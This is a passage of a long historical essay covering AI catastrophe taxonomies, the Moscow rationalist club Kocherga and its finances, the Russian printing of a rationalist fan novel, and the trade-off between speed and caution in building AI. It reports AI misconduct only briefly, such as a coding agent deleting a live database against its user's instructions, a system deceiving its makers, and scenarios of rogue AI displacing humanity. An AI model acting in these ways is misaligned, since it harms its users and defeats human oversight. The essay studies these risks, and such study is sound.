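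Yampolskiy's cell shows that the AI's designers may have tested the system thoroughly and released it in good condition, so more careful design would not have been enough. But the same cell also includes a hacker who turns a superintelligence against humanity. That danger belongs to a different period and requires quite different defences, and the scheme cannot separate the two.

Turchin and Denkenberger's table puts the pathogen several rows away from superintelligence. It also shows that the pathogen could come long before anyone builds a superintelligence, and that AI alignment would do little to prevent it, because the danger comes from an AI that does exactly what its user wants. The table does not distinguish between someone who uses another party's AI and someone who trains their own. A company can refuse the first person's request or check who its customers are, but the second person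 doesn't depend on a company that could do so. Yampolskiy's columns do capture this difference, because a system built to make the pathogen would be dangerous before deployment.

Neither scheme covers what happens after the design. Someone would still have to make the germ and release it, and doctors might notice the outbreak and contain it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, handles this better by following each danger from its source through an event to the harm. He also describes each danger by seven properties, such as whether anybody intended it and whether one agent or several caused it, and suggests countermeasures for many of the possible values. For deliberate misuse, these include checking customers' identity and protecting the model itself better. He classes the reach of biological and similar weapons as "internalized",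 which he defines as affecting mainly those directly involved. That label is hard to accept, because nearly all the victims of an epidemic are bystanders.

### What later taxonomies kept

Chin's review describes both early schemes and many newer ones. One of these, from an overview by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside (2023), divides catastrophic AI risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Three of the four fit Yampolskiy's causes reasonably well. The race doesn't fit naturally, because it can end badly even if every developer behaves sensibly given what the others are doing.

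| Hendrycks and others | Closest in Yampolskiy | Closest in Turchin and Denkenberger |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | On purpose | People who want to do harm |
| AI race | None | Many agents whose rivalry harms everyone |
| Organisational risks | By mistake | Human error, or risks taken for profit |
| Rogue AIs | By mistake, or from the system itself | AIs with the wrong goals |

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) sort risks by who is accountable. Chin summarizes their six types as harm for which nobody in particular is responsible, effects bigger than expected, effects worse than expected, harm that a company knows about and doesn't care about, criminal use of AI as a weapon, and state use of AI as a weapon. This divides Yampolskiy's "on purpose" category between criminals and states, who require different responses. The indifferent company closely resembles Turchin and Denkenberger's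 people who take risks for profit.

A resemblance doesn't prove influence, and the citations are mixed. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) cites Critch and Russell but neither of the early classifications. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cites Hendrycks and a paper that Turchin and Yampolskiy wrote with twelve others, but neither classification.

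Yampolskiy's taxonomy had its greatest influence through *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database maintained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. Slattery and colleagues wanted to combine the many existing lists of AI risks. To classify causes, they started with Yampolskiy's scheme because it was simple, comprehensive and widely cited, then revised it three times as they found risks that didn't fit.

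The main change Slattery and colleagues make corrects a confusion in the original, where "on purpose" and "by mistake" describe an intention but "from the system itself" describes the source of the harm. A system that deliberately deceives its makers therefore falls into the same category as one that harms them through its own miscalculation. Slattery and colleagues ask separately whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was an expected result, and whether it came before or after deployment. They no longer list the environment as a cause, so the cosmic ray has no separate category. They also concede that developers now update and retrain systems after release, which makes "before" and "after" harder to tell apart than they were in 2015.

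By 2026 the database contained 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Slattery and colleagues attributed 42 per cent of them to AI systems and 38 per cent to people, and placed 62 per cent after deployment and 13 per cent before it. These figures reflect the risks writers have thought of, which may differ a good deal from what is likely to happen. Only 7 per cent of the frameworks covered dangers that arise when several AIs interact, though Turchin and Denkenberger had given the subject a column and a chapter in their 2018 article.

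Critch and Tsimerman tried to cover every case in a different way. They consider only events in which all or nearly all humans are killed, and classify them by whether anyone intended to kill. If nobody did, the event is unintentional. Otherwise, the intention belonged to a state, another institution, an individual or an AI. Every possible case falls into at least one of these five categories, which a list of examples can't guarantee. But the categories are very broad and don't specify how powerful the AI has to be. Critch and Tsimerman's unintentional scenario is close to one that Turchin and Denkenberger include, in which an automated economy no longer needs people. In the 2025 version, robots own most things and vote, solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and people starve. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates, so the addictive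 entertainment scenario of 2018 would not count.

Later schemes mostly omit the stages of AI power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) instead combines three causes (misuse, misalignment, and the effects of AI on society as a whole) with the severity of the harm, from injuries to one person to existential catastrophe. Severity is easier to apply than a forecast of how AI will develop, but it doesn't show which danger will arrive first.

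### Scenarios and real incidents

Grey and Segerie mention a public database of over 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Two well-known incidents from 2025 fit the early schemes. In July, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database after its user had told it to change nothing, an example of a mistake after deployment. That month Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, praised Hitler. The company blamed an update that had led the chatbot to echo extremist posts. Yampolskiy had warned that a system learning from bad examples could turn out like "a human raised by wolves", and cited IBM's Watson, which had picked up swearing.

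In November Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. Yampolskiy's scheme would class this as harm done on purpose after deployment. The campaign also fits Turchin and Denkenberger's column for people who want to do harm, which includes both hackers and states.

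These incidents match the causes in the two schemes much better than they match the outcomes. None came close to ending civilisation, and nothing has happened that resembles a hostile AI from space, a friendly system corrupted by a cosmic ray or a world government that halts. Some of the milder predictions have fully come true. For example, language models can easily write the personalised deceptive emails that Turchin and Denkenberger expected.

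Turchin and Denkenberger's stages of AI development have held up less well than their columns. They pictured a long period of narrow AI, with each system good at one thing, followed by a general AI that improves itself. The leading systems of 2026 aren't narrow, because the same model can write software, translate and answer medical questions. They also don't match the second description, because none of them is secretly rewriting its own code. They are perhaps closest to what Turchin and Denkenberger call "seed AI", the earliest part of the young stage, in which humans and an AI improve the AI together. For the date of human-level AI, the two used a survey of researchers that gave a 50 per cent chance by 2061. By 2026 that date looked late, because AI systems were already helping to build their successors.

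### What to do first

A list of several dozen catastrophes may leave readers unsure which one to work on. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) raises this problem with Yampolskiy's matrix, which aims to cover every path to a dangerous system regardless of its likelihood or potential damage. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their later database also omits the risks' likelihood and severity. According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), each class of AI catastrophe may have its own pattern of losses, and nobody knows the average or extreme losses for any class.

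Turchin and Denkenberger left the relative probabilities to later work. They defended the list as a necessary first step, because people can't assign sensible probabilities until they know what the possibilities are. If somebody gives two scenarios 50 per cent each but has overlooked a third that is the most likely of all, both figures are badly wrong. This is a good reason to make a list, but also to stop adding to it once new entries are much less likely than the old ones. The list has probably reached that point when it includes an AI that doubts its own existence.

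Both early schemes give some indication of priorities. Yampolskiy put malice first. Turchin and Denkenberger thought that researchers were neglecting the dangers of narrow and young AI, which would come sooner and which alignment research wouldn't solve. The order of their rows also suggests dealing with the early dangers first, since people who don't survive those will never face the late ones. But some work for the later stages may take decades, in which case people have to start it long before they need the results.

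Even accurate probabilities wouldn't be enough to decide which catastrophe to work on, because some dangers are easier to reduce than others. If one catastrophe has a 5 per cent chance of happening and a year's work would remove a fiftieth of that risk, the work lowers the total danger by 0.1 percentage points. If another has a 1 per cent chance and the same work would remove half of it, the total falls by 0.5 points, so the less likely catastrophe is the better one to work on. A classification can help if its categories correspond to people who could act, as the columns for human agents do.

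The list also mixes disasters of very different sizes. By the reasoning of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, evidence that a computer virus could spread worldwide isn't evidence that nobody would stop it or that no group of survivors would recover. Turchin and Denkenberger describe the spread in most detail and say much less about the survivors, although both had written about survival elsewhere.

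*Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale* (2018), published in the journal *Futures*, proposes a six-colour scale for ranking whole fields of risk. It is modelled on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to tell the public how dangerous an asteroid is. The colour depends mainly on the probability of a disaster in the next hundred years, adjusted for its severity and other factors, and each colour corresponds to a level of preventive effort.

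- Red: artificial intelligence.
- Orange: nanotechnology, synthetic biology, full-scale nuclear war, and a large worldwide loss of harvests.
- Yellow: natural pandemics, supervolcanoes and global warming.
- Green: asteroids.

A colour is easier to remember than a probability and implies less precision. But the green for asteroids is based on measurement and the red for AI on judgment, and the colours don't show the difference. The scale also gives AI a single colour, so it could help a government choose between addressing AI and volcanoes, but not decide whether to begin its work on AI with viruses, laboratory accidents or superintelligence.

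### Fourteen authors and the long term

How to rank the catastrophes also depends on what people value, a question that Turchin and Yampolskiy took up in the paper later cited in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) considers where humanity might go over millions or billions of years. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in the United States led the work. The fourteen authors included Robin Hanson, who had written Overcoming Bias with Yudkowsky, and Anders Sandberg from Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Turchin, who had begun by translating the work of English-speaking researchers, was now writing with them. He was the only author who gave a Russian affiliation, still the Science for Life Extension Foundation. Yampolskiy also edited a book, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, to which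 Turchin and Denkenberger contributed a chapter, *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*.

Baum and colleagues describe four kinds of future. Civilisation may stay roughly as it is, suffer a catastrophe, change completely through new technology, or spread into space. They think the first is unlikely to last, if only because the Sun and the Earth will change. The kinds can overlap, since a new technology such as AI might lead either to a catastrophe or to expansion into space. Their graphs show civilisation rising, falling or staying level, but they deliberately left the vertical axis unlabelled because ethical theories disagree about what to measure. Some count total happiness, others the average or the position of the worst off, and some give more weight to suffering than to happiness.

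To show what follows for the present, they assume that all welfare counts equally whenever it occurs, though they stress that not all of them hold this view. Depending on the facts, this view alone could justify any of five priorities: preventing extinction, preventing any permanent loss of advanced civilisation, speeding up new technology, speeding up the settlement of space, or improving life now. Faster technology would come first, for example, if a breakthrough could arrive before a catastrophe did. Improving life now would be best if people today can't change the distant future, or can't tell how their actions would change it.

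Baum and colleagues also define human civilisation to include any civilisation descended from the present human population, even one run by human-made robots. They chose this definition so that they could discuss the far future without repeatedly asking whether its inhabitants were still human. Turchin and Denkenberger's table lists "robots replace humans" as a catastrophe, but under the broader definition human civilisation could continue after that event and grow for a billion years with no humans in it.

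## The Kocherga club, 2015 to its closure

In August 2015, two months after Turchin's talk on AI scenarios, Vyacheslav Matyukhin and Pion Gaibaryan found an affordable basement to rent in Moscow. They opened it to the public in September as Kocherga. Gaibaryan had studied philosophy, first at Southern Federal University and then at HSE University in Moscow. In an HSE University interview, *Pion Gaybaryan on Philosophy and Success*, she talks about building an "ideological business" that would be comfortable for "nerds". Matyukhin worked on the club full-time from the start. He paid for the opening and most of the later losses with a Yandex stock bonus worth $50,000 to $100,000.

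*Kocherga* is Russian for a fireplace poker. The name refers to a talk Karl Popper gave in Cambridge in October 1946, in which he argued that philosophy has real problems to solve. Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought it had only puzzles about language, picked up a poker while disagreeing with him. Popper later wrote that when Wittgenstein asked him for an example of a moral rule, he suggested not threatening visiting speakers with pokers. The name suits a club about the faults of human judgment because other people in the room remembered the evening differently.

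### Four rooms and a clock

The club was on Bolshaya Dorogomilovskaya Street, half below ground in a block of flats. It had four rooms totalling 106 square metres. The Lecture Room held 20 people comfortably and up to 40 when necessary. The GEB Room, apparently named after Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had a portrait of Gödel, a picture by Escher and music by Bach. The Chinese Room already had Chinese-style wallpaper when the club moved in. The name was also a joking reference to John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man follows rules to answer messages in Chinese without understanding the language. The Summer Room, the smallest, had strong lamps for light therapy in winter.

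Anticafes were already familiar in Moscow. Michigan Public's *Rubles For Minutes, Not Mochas, At Russian Cafe Chain* (2013) describes one called Tsiferblat ("Clockface"), which provided printers and art supplies. Kocherga charged 2.5 rubles a minute, about $2.40 an hour, and the fee covered nearly all events. Regular visitors could buy a monthly pass for $40 to $80.

Matyukhin compared the club with REACH, a rationalist community space in Berkeley, California, which didn't charge for entry. He accepted that Kocherga's fee kept some people away. But it paid part of the rent, and he thought a free space in the middle of Moscow would soon fill with people looking for somewhere to work. Kocherga also didn't let anyone stay the night, because it had no shower and the neighbours might have taken it for an illegal hostel and had it evicted.

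### The accounts for 2018

By August 2018 Matyukhin's savings were almost gone. He published the club's accounts and an appeal for donations in *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*.

| Monthly cost | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Rent | 3,500 |
| Salaries for receptionists and one manager | 1,700 |
| Matyukhin's own living costs | 1,000 |
| Taxes | about 900 |
| Coffee, tea, biscuits, paper and other supplies | 800 |
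| Repairs and equipment | about 500 |
| Cleaning | 300 |
| Total | about 8,700 |

Visitors paid a total of 5,000 to 5,500 dollars a month for time spent at the club, and workshops and other training brought in 1,500 to 3,500. Total revenue was 6,000 to 9,000 dollars, so the club usually lost between 1,000 and 3,000 a month. The losses were shrinking, and Matyukhin now thought a loss of 1,500 dollars was bad, though a year earlier he had thought it normal. He believed the club could break even within a few months, but he distrusted this forecast because he had been overconfident about the same thing in each of the two previous years.

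The club had about 1,000 visits a month, so an average visit brought in a little over five dollars, the price of just over two hours. Matyukhin estimated that an ordinary café takes 10 to 20 dollars from a customer who stays for one or two hours, or about 10 dollars an hour. An anticafe takes a quarter of that, but it competes for the same premises, so landlords can charge what an ordinary café can afford. At 2.40 dollars an hour, Kocherga needed nearly 1,500 visitor-hours a month, or almost 50 a day, just to cover the rent.

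Some anticafes solve this problem by cutting prices and packing their rooms with schoolchildren, who come for the board games and video games. This would have been hard at Kocherga even if Matyukhin had wanted to do it, because the air conditioning was barely tolerable, which visitors noticed most on busy days. He didn't have the 5,000 dollars that an upgrade would have cost.

Teaching earned far more per person than hourly visits. A two-day workshop cost 20,000 rubles (320 dollars) per person, though one or two students usually came free or at a large discount. Eight people paying full price brought in 2,560 dollars, as much as visitors paid for more than 1,000 hours. But few people could afford a workshop. The price was nearly half the average monthly pay in Russia that year, although wages in Moscow were higher. Matyukhin had doubled the price in 2018 without losing many customers, and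 doubted he could raise it much further.

The club also faced risks that didn't appear in the monthly figures. Matyukhin ran it as a sole proprietor, so he was personally liable for its debts. The lease lasted a year at a time, and the landlord was trying to sell the basement. The full price was about $250,000, and Matyukhin would have seriously considered a mortgage if someone had given him $100,000. He mainly asked for smaller sums, writing that an extra $1,000 a month would greatly improve the club's chances and that with $2,000 he could be confident of keeping it open. The readers who announced pledges under his appeal offered $20, $30 or $50 each.

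### A week at the club

Kocherga held 40 to 50 public events a month. The smaller ones drew three to five people and the larger ones 20 to 30. Matyukhin gave the programme for a typical week in 2018:

- Monday: a "rationality dojo", or practice session, on premortems, and a mathematics seminar on combinatorics.
- Tuesday: street epistemology.
- Wednesday: a talk by Viktoria Valikova of the medical charity Health & Help, and a game night with Fallacymania.
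- Thursday: practice in nonviolent communication, a method of settling conflicts by stating feelings and needs without blame.
- Friday: a reading club for the Sequences.
- Saturday: a talk on cognitive reappraisal, which means changing an emotion by seeing its cause in a different way.
- Sunday: the LessWrong meetup, with sessions on rational habits, the Great Depression and decision theory.

Street epistemology was the most popular regular event, with about 20 people every week. It grew out of an exercise in which pairs of members examined each other's beliefs. In 2017 two members proposed making this a weekly meeting, using a method that skeptics had developed for talking to strangers about religion and pseudoscience. One person states a belief and rates their confidence in it from zero to 100. The other asks about their reasons for that confidence and whether anything could change it.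 Matyukhin thought beginners found this more approachable than LessWrong's essays.

He had started many of the events and handed them over to others. He led the dojos for two years before somebody else took over. After he ran two one-day sessions on nonviolent communication, a participant volunteered to hold one every week and was still doing so more than a year later. The Sunday meetups needed no work from him. He also wrote software that posted announcements to three websites and collected attendance figures, which cut the work for each event from 20 or 30 minutes to about five. At 45 events a month, this saved between 11 and 19 hours. Visitors used another of his programs to choose between pairs of biscuits, and he and others analysed the results with statistical models.

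Members with a club card received yudcoins, the group's betting currency, on every visit and could use them for a small discount. Unlike the pasta and buttons of earlier years, the coins therefore had some value after the evening ended.

Few members found the group through LessWrong's English site, but the organisers kept posting there because those who did were usually a great fit, according to *Moscow*, a notice for a January 2017 meeting.

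### Two days of applied rationality

Matyukhin and Gaibaryan had opened the club mainly to run workshops like those of the Center for Applied Rationality. Matyukhin had never attended one. The Moscow organisers put together a course from the centre's published techniques and the research behind them. In the winter before his 2018 report, he got a copy of the centre's handbook from a former participant and found nothing in it that contradicted what they had been teaching.

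Each workshop had 6 to 15 participants. By August 2018 the club had held 15 workshops, including one in Saint Petersburg, and had more than 150 graduates. It had also run three-week courses with the same content and homework, training for companies, and a two-week programme at a children's summer camp.

The first class was goal factoring, a way to check whether an activity is worth its cost. Take a man who goes to the gym three evenings a week and dislikes it. He would work through these steps:

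1. He lists everything the gym does for him. It keeps him fit, gets him away from his desk and lets him see a friend who trains there.
2. For each goal, he looks for another way to reach it that costs less or that he would enjoy more. He could cycle to work and have dinner with the friend once a week.
3. He imagines that he has already made the change. If he feels only relief, he tries it.
4. If something still seems to be missing, he has left a goal off the list. Perhaps he likes being someone who goes to the gym. He adds this and starts again.

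The third step matters most because people often don't know why they do things, and a tidy list can leave out the real reason.

In a premortem, a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein, people look for faults in a plan before they carry it out. For example, the leader of a group organising a conference asks everyone to imagine that it is the day after and the conference was a disaster. Each person spends a few minutes writing down what happened. One writes that the main speaker cancelled, another that 60 people came to a room for 40. The group picks the most believable story, changes the plan to prevent it and repeats the exercise. Assuming that the plan failed makes finding a fault no longer seem disloyal, whereas people who are only asked what could go wrong tend to defend the plan, especially in front of whoever made it.

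| Day | Other classes | What participants learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inner simulator | To test a plan by asking how surprised they would be if it failed |
| 1 | Expected utility | To weigh each possible result by its probability |
| 1 | Resolve cycles (optional) | To set a timer for a few minutes and try to solve a problem completely |
| 2 | Trigger-action plans and deliberate practice | To tie an action to a cue, and to train the weakest part of a skill |
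| 2 | Aversion factoring | To find out what exactly makes a task unpleasant, then remove it or accept it |
| 2 | Getting Things Done (optional) | To keep tasks on lists and out of their heads |
| 2 | Internal double crux | To treat two conflicting wishes as two people, and look for the belief on which the conflict turns |
| 2 | Probabilities | To start from how similar cases turned out, then adjust with Bayes's theorem |
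| 2 | Recursion (optional) | To use the techniques on the problem of learning the techniques |

The class on expected utility was more mathematical than the others. It covered the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that anyone with sufficiently consistent preferences acts as if they were maximising the average value of some quantity, their "utility". It also covered prospect theory, in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how real people choose. For example, many people refuse a coin toss that wins 150 dollars or loses 100, even though it gains 25 dollars on average. According to prospect theory, people give a loss about twice the weight of an equal gain, so the possible loss of 100 feels like 200 and outweighs the 150.

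Nobody measured whether the workshop worked. In 2018 Matyukhin hoped to study participants over the long term, as the American centre had done with its own, but he hadn't begun. He had also collected data on how often card-holders came back, but hadn't had time to analyse it. He was sure that the club had changed many lives, and wrote that people had met partners, found jobs and changed careers because of it. Any lively club with a thousand visits a month could plausibly have those effects, even without teaching Bayes's theorem. The steady sales after the price doubled show that people wanted the workshop, but not that they reasoned better afterwards.

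The organisers could have tested the workshops fairly by accepting twice as many applicants as they had places, choosing half at random for the next workshop, and comparing the two groups before the second one attended. But with about ten people in each workshop, they would have needed years to detect any effect that wasn't large.

### How narrow a club should be

People told Matyukhin dozens of times that the club would fail for lack of visitors unless it added art, history, public speaking and music. Some also said that they didn't understand mathematics and felt left out. He answered that these subjects were popular everywhere, and that if Kocherga took them up, it would gradually turn into an ordinary anticafe and the people he most wanted would have no special reason to come. He preferred to lose some visitors and income.

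He therefore kept to the rule that the club refused art classes, poetry evenings and yoga from outsiders, though it might consider one from a member it knew. Rationalists call such a rule a "Schelling fence", after the economist Thomas Schelling. It is an easily recognised line that people hold because they would find it hard to stop anywhere else once they had crossed it. One poetry evening would do no harm, but the club would then have no obvious reason to refuse a second.

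His critics were right that money mattered. At just over five dollars a visit, the club needed roughly 200 to 600 more visits a month to cover its losses, an increase of 20 to 60 percent. A few popular events a week might have brought in the lower number. The best-attended event, street epistemology, was also one of the easiest for newcomers, which supported the critics' case. Matyukhin had already made some concessions. The club had bought two PlayStation consoles after long resisting the idea. It also invited well-known popular science speakers, taught games at a science festival called Geek Picnic and hosted a conference on critical thinking. Some people who came for a guest speaker later joined the rationalists.

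The disagreement was partly about what kind of people to attract. Matyukhin acknowledged that many core members were neurodivergent and that their manners put some visitors off. He wanted to improve the group's social skills, but said he would still choose someone who was good at mathematics and awkward with people over someone who was sociable and bad at mathematics. This helped the club later, because the fund manager who recommended it for a grant particularly valued its emphasis on careful thinking.

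### 21,000 copies of a fan novel

Kocherga reached its largest audience through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. On 17 July 2018 Mikhail Samin, a former head of Russia's Pastafarian Church (a parody religion), began raising money to print the Russian translation in three volumes. He had about 200 helpers and planned to print 1,000 copies. The campaign reached its goal of 1.086 million rubles within 30 hours. When it ended on 30 September, 7,278 people had given 11.4 million rubles, about 175,000 dollars. It held the record for Russia's largest crowdfunding project for one day, until a board game overtook it.

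Samin printed 21,000 copies. The edition had to be non-commercial because J. K. Rowling and her agents had refused a Russian publisher's request to sell the book. Yudkowsky wrote an introduction for the edition. About 11,000 copies went to the campaign's backers, and Kocherga, the main collection point in Moscow, handed out around 5,000 copies to 3,000 people.

Most of these readers knew the novel but had hardly heard of LessWrong or effective altruism. Matyukhin designed a folded leaflet to go with every set, and the first letters of the events it listed spelled a phrase from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. He said people liked the leaflet but didn't say how many of the 3,000 came back for an event, which would have been a better test of it.

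Samin sent many of the remaining copies to students who had won prizes in national and international olympiads, which are competitions in subjects such as mathematics, physics and computer science. *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* (Samin 2025) gives the number of winners as 1,500, including more than 60 medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. Another 2,126 copies went to libraries. By February 2025, about 15,000 copies had gone to readers or libraries, and 6,000 were still in storage. The campaign's money had run out, and the organisers had spent about 2.2 million rubles of their own on postage and on other books, including *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on the dangers of AI.

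The plan was to interest talented students in the novel, then write to them about careers in which they could do the most good, including work on AI. Almost nobody wrote to them, although the winners' contact details were available. Samin could report only one message, sent to some of the younger winners about a fellowship, which a couple of them won. He believed that a Russian-speaking researcher could do more good by contacting the medallists than by doing most kinds of technical alignment research, and asked for someone to take over the task.

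There is some reason to think that reading the book leads people to effective altruism. People involved in the campaign reported that most Russian effective altruists had started with the novel and gone on to the Sequences. But this leaves out the readers who never became effective altruists. Even if 100 recipients of the first 15,000 copies had done so, that would be fewer than one for every hundred copies.

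Mikhail Yagudin, of the group Effective Altruism Russia, separately asked for 28,000 dollars to give the novel to 650 participants in two olympiads, the European girls' contest in Kyiv in 2019 and the international one planned for Saint Petersburg in 2020. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) recommends granting the request, arguing that such students are gifted and haven't yet made big decisions about their lives. A private donor paid before the fund's parent organisation had decided. Critics objected that the books cost 43 dollars a copy and had little to do with effective altruism, which cheaper books explained directly.

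### The search for a grant

To help cover the club's losses, Matyukhin applied in December 2018 for a community building grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. The centre turned him down but invited him to try again. He didn't apply in the next round because it had only 150,000 dollars to award and he would have been competing with Effective Altruism Russia. A second fund told him it wasn't interested and referred him back to the centre. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund then suggested that he apply there. Matyukhin replied that for some reason he had thought that fund wasn't relevant to the club.

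The fund pays for work that may improve humanity's distant future, much of it on AI. In spring 2019 it gave Kocherga $50,000 of the $875,150 it granted to 21 recipients. In his application, Matyukhin argued that there was a wide gap between groups that meet once a month and the few large communities where most of the important work gets done. He wanted to build an organisation and software that would help a group close that gap, and that other cities could copy. He planned to hire two more people, improve the workshops and build a website where members could arrange their own meetings.

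Oliver Habryka, who wrote the fund's explanation, admired the translations, the printing campaign and the club's culture. But he feared that closer ties with effective altruism might weaken the club's interest in good reasoning, as he thought they had in some other local groups. He knew of no major insight or unusually talented person from the Russian community, but suspected this was because of the language barrier. Since he expected most progress to happen in English, he mainly hoped the grant would help talented Russians reach the people already working on the subject abroad.

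Habryka wrongly described the club as financially self-sustaining. Matyukhin's accounts from the previous August showed a loss in most months, and in his application he asked for money to cover costs until the club could make a profit. At the 2018 rate of loss, $50,000 would have kept the club open for between 17 months and four years. The money would have run out sooner with two new salaries to pay.

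Two years later Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, reviewed 23 of the fund's grants and judged this one "as successful as expected". Six of the 23 did better, six did worse, and six left too little information to judge. Sempere relied mostly on Matyukhin's own account of Kocherga, since the club's website was in Russian. According to Matyukhin, the grant kept the club open until 2020, after which the club supported itself. Sempere found the case for the club's impact much the same as three years earlier. The grant had thus achieved its immediate purpose, but there was still no evidence of what the club had done for effective altruism or AI safety.

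### Effective altruism and AI safety in Moscow

The Moscow rationalists first tried to start an effective altruism group in 2016. After a few meetings they had run out of things to say in introductory talks, so five or six people formed a team to do something practical, but they couldn't agree on what. They translated parts of a handbook on effective altruism, though some people opposed translating it. Most of those who cared only about AI safety planned to emigrate, while others wanted room for people who weren't hardcore rationalists, and perhaps for local Russian causes.

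"Earning to give", one of the movement's main ideas at the time, also didn't suit Russia. It means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary, and Russian salaries were much lower than American ones. The team faded for lack of time, organisation and a common aim, and several attempts to revive it had failed by 2018. Matyukhin thought the team needed one enthusiastic person with management skills and about ten free hours a week. He had considered taking this on himself, but he already had three or four roles at the club.

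Alexey Ivanov had more success in Saint Petersburg. He looked after the movement's Russian online resources, gave introductory talks and organised meetings on AI safety. In 2018 Matyukhin called him the main promoter of effective altruism in Russia.

Kocherga contributed to AI safety mostly indirectly. None of the events in Matyukhin's typical week was about AI, although decision theory and the Sequences are part of the background to Yudkowsky's work on it. The club could introduce people to the arguments and to others who took them seriously. Matyukhin thought it probably increased the number of Russians who went on to work in AI safety or moved to the United States, but admitted that this was hard to measure.

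If the members most concerned about AI did leave, the club lost them just as they became useful to the field. Habryka wanted this to happen. A good researcher was as useful in California as in Moscow, and probably more so, to a fund concerned with AI everywhere. But the club needed organisers, and each departure made the work harder for those who stayed.

### From the basement to Zoom

Kocherga closed its rooms during the Covid-19 pandemic and moved its events to Zoom. In 2021 it was holding 8 to 12 events a week, about as many as in the basement, with 100 to 120 registrations. It also sold some training online. Matyukhin said he had been somewhat burnt out but had become more hopeful about the club's value to effective altruism. He also reported that the club was financially independent in this period, which was easier to achieve without rent, previously its largest expense.

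Kocherga's reading club, *Эссе с LessWrong* ("Essays from LessWrong"), left notes on some of its sessions from these years. In August 2020 members discussed an essay in which Scott Alexander, the author of Slate Star Codex, defends honesty and politeness towards political opponents. Somebody asked whether chivalry between enemies in war was still a relevant example, since there had been none in the Second World War. A year later the group read Alexander's argument that reasoned debate is an "asymmetric weapon", which works better for people who are right. He argues that violence and emotional films work equally well for both sides, so winning with them is a matter of luck. Some members doubted that facts were any different, since opponents can also use facts against each other.

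In December 2021 they discussed Nate Soares's essays on guilt. One participant suggested that Soares wrote them to keep people who feel personally responsible for preventing existential risks from breaking down under the strain. The last dated session was a lecture on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It covered Yudkowsky's collected Sequences and ended with Friendly AI. According to the notes, it is naive to expect that an AI will simply arrive and put everything in order.

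Matyukhin left Russia after the invasion, and the project was mostly dead from then on. When a reader of his 2018 report later asked whether Kocherga was still active, he said it was not, and that a few months earlier he and the others had shut down the remaining chats and archived the website. He was probably writing in late 2024 or 2025, since the reader mentioned that the last comment on the report was six years old, and the earlier comments date from the second half of 2018.

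In 2018 he listed what might close the club: running out of money, losing the lease, or an emergency when there were no savings to cover it. A premortem on that list would have led him to look for a grant and a safer lease, and he did find the grant. But a premortem could hardly have prepared him for a pandemic followed by a war. He has sometimes thought of writing a postmortem but isn't sure he ever will.

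## Ending ageing soon or building AI carefully

About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), most of them from diseases that come with age. If a superintelligence could cure ageing, each year without one would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. But if people build one before they know how to control it, it may kill everyone. In 2012 Batin and Turchin presented immortality and catastrophe as the two possible outcomes of the century. Between 2017 and 2019 they and several colleagues tried to show that people could pursue immortality without risking catastrophe.

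### The case for speed and the case for caution

Turchin came to think that only AI could make people immortal. In the discussion of his *Immortality Roadmap*, he explained that he had first named Plan A "Victory on aging", but that without AI or mind uploading, life extension could give people a thousand years at most. He therefore made surviving until Friendly AI the aim of the plan. Boing Boing's *Scientist proposes new plan to resurrect the dead with a Dyson sphere* (2021) quotes a version in which a young optimist can "simply do nothing – or just fund MIRI", the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, while older people have to move from one method of life extension to the next as each becomes available.

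Batin, Turchin and colleagues (2017) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension* that if human-level AI arrives within two decades, most people alive today can use it to live almost indefinitely. If it takes until the end of the century, they expect most of those people to die first unless other treatments keep them alive. A blunter LessWrong post, *Saying the quiet part out loud*, has no known link to the Russians. Its writer admits to gambling the whole future of civilisation on a preference for their own life and the lives of people around them. They add that people alive now will probably survive together or die together, and that at present everyone dies.

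Turchin also argued for caution. In his 2019 plan for personal survival, he names three ways to speed up progress: superhuman AI, a lot of money, and an emergency such as a war. He calls the pursuit of superhuman AI dangerous and prefers money, estimating that research on ageing could make good use of about 100 billion dollars a year. He concludes from the history of nuclear technology and transplants that people can speed up a technology by about ten years but delay it by more than fifty. He also says that anyone who wants to live forever should work against global catastrophes, because one would end the attempt.

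### What a year of waiting costs

A simple illustrative calculation compares the two cases for one person. Suppose this person will live for a very long time if and only if a safe superintelligence arrives before they die. Let m be their chance of dying in the coming year, and p the chance that an AI launched today would kill everyone.

If the launch happens today, the person's chance of a very long life is 1 − p. If the builders wait a year and reduce the danger from p to q, the person must first survive that year, so the chance becomes (1 − m) × (1 − q). Waiting improves the person's chance only if it cuts the danger by more than about m × (1 − p). The ages in the table are rough and apply to rich countries.

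| Yearly risk of death (m) | Typical age | Cut needed if p is 20% | Cut needed if p is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | thirties | 0.08 points | 0.05 points |
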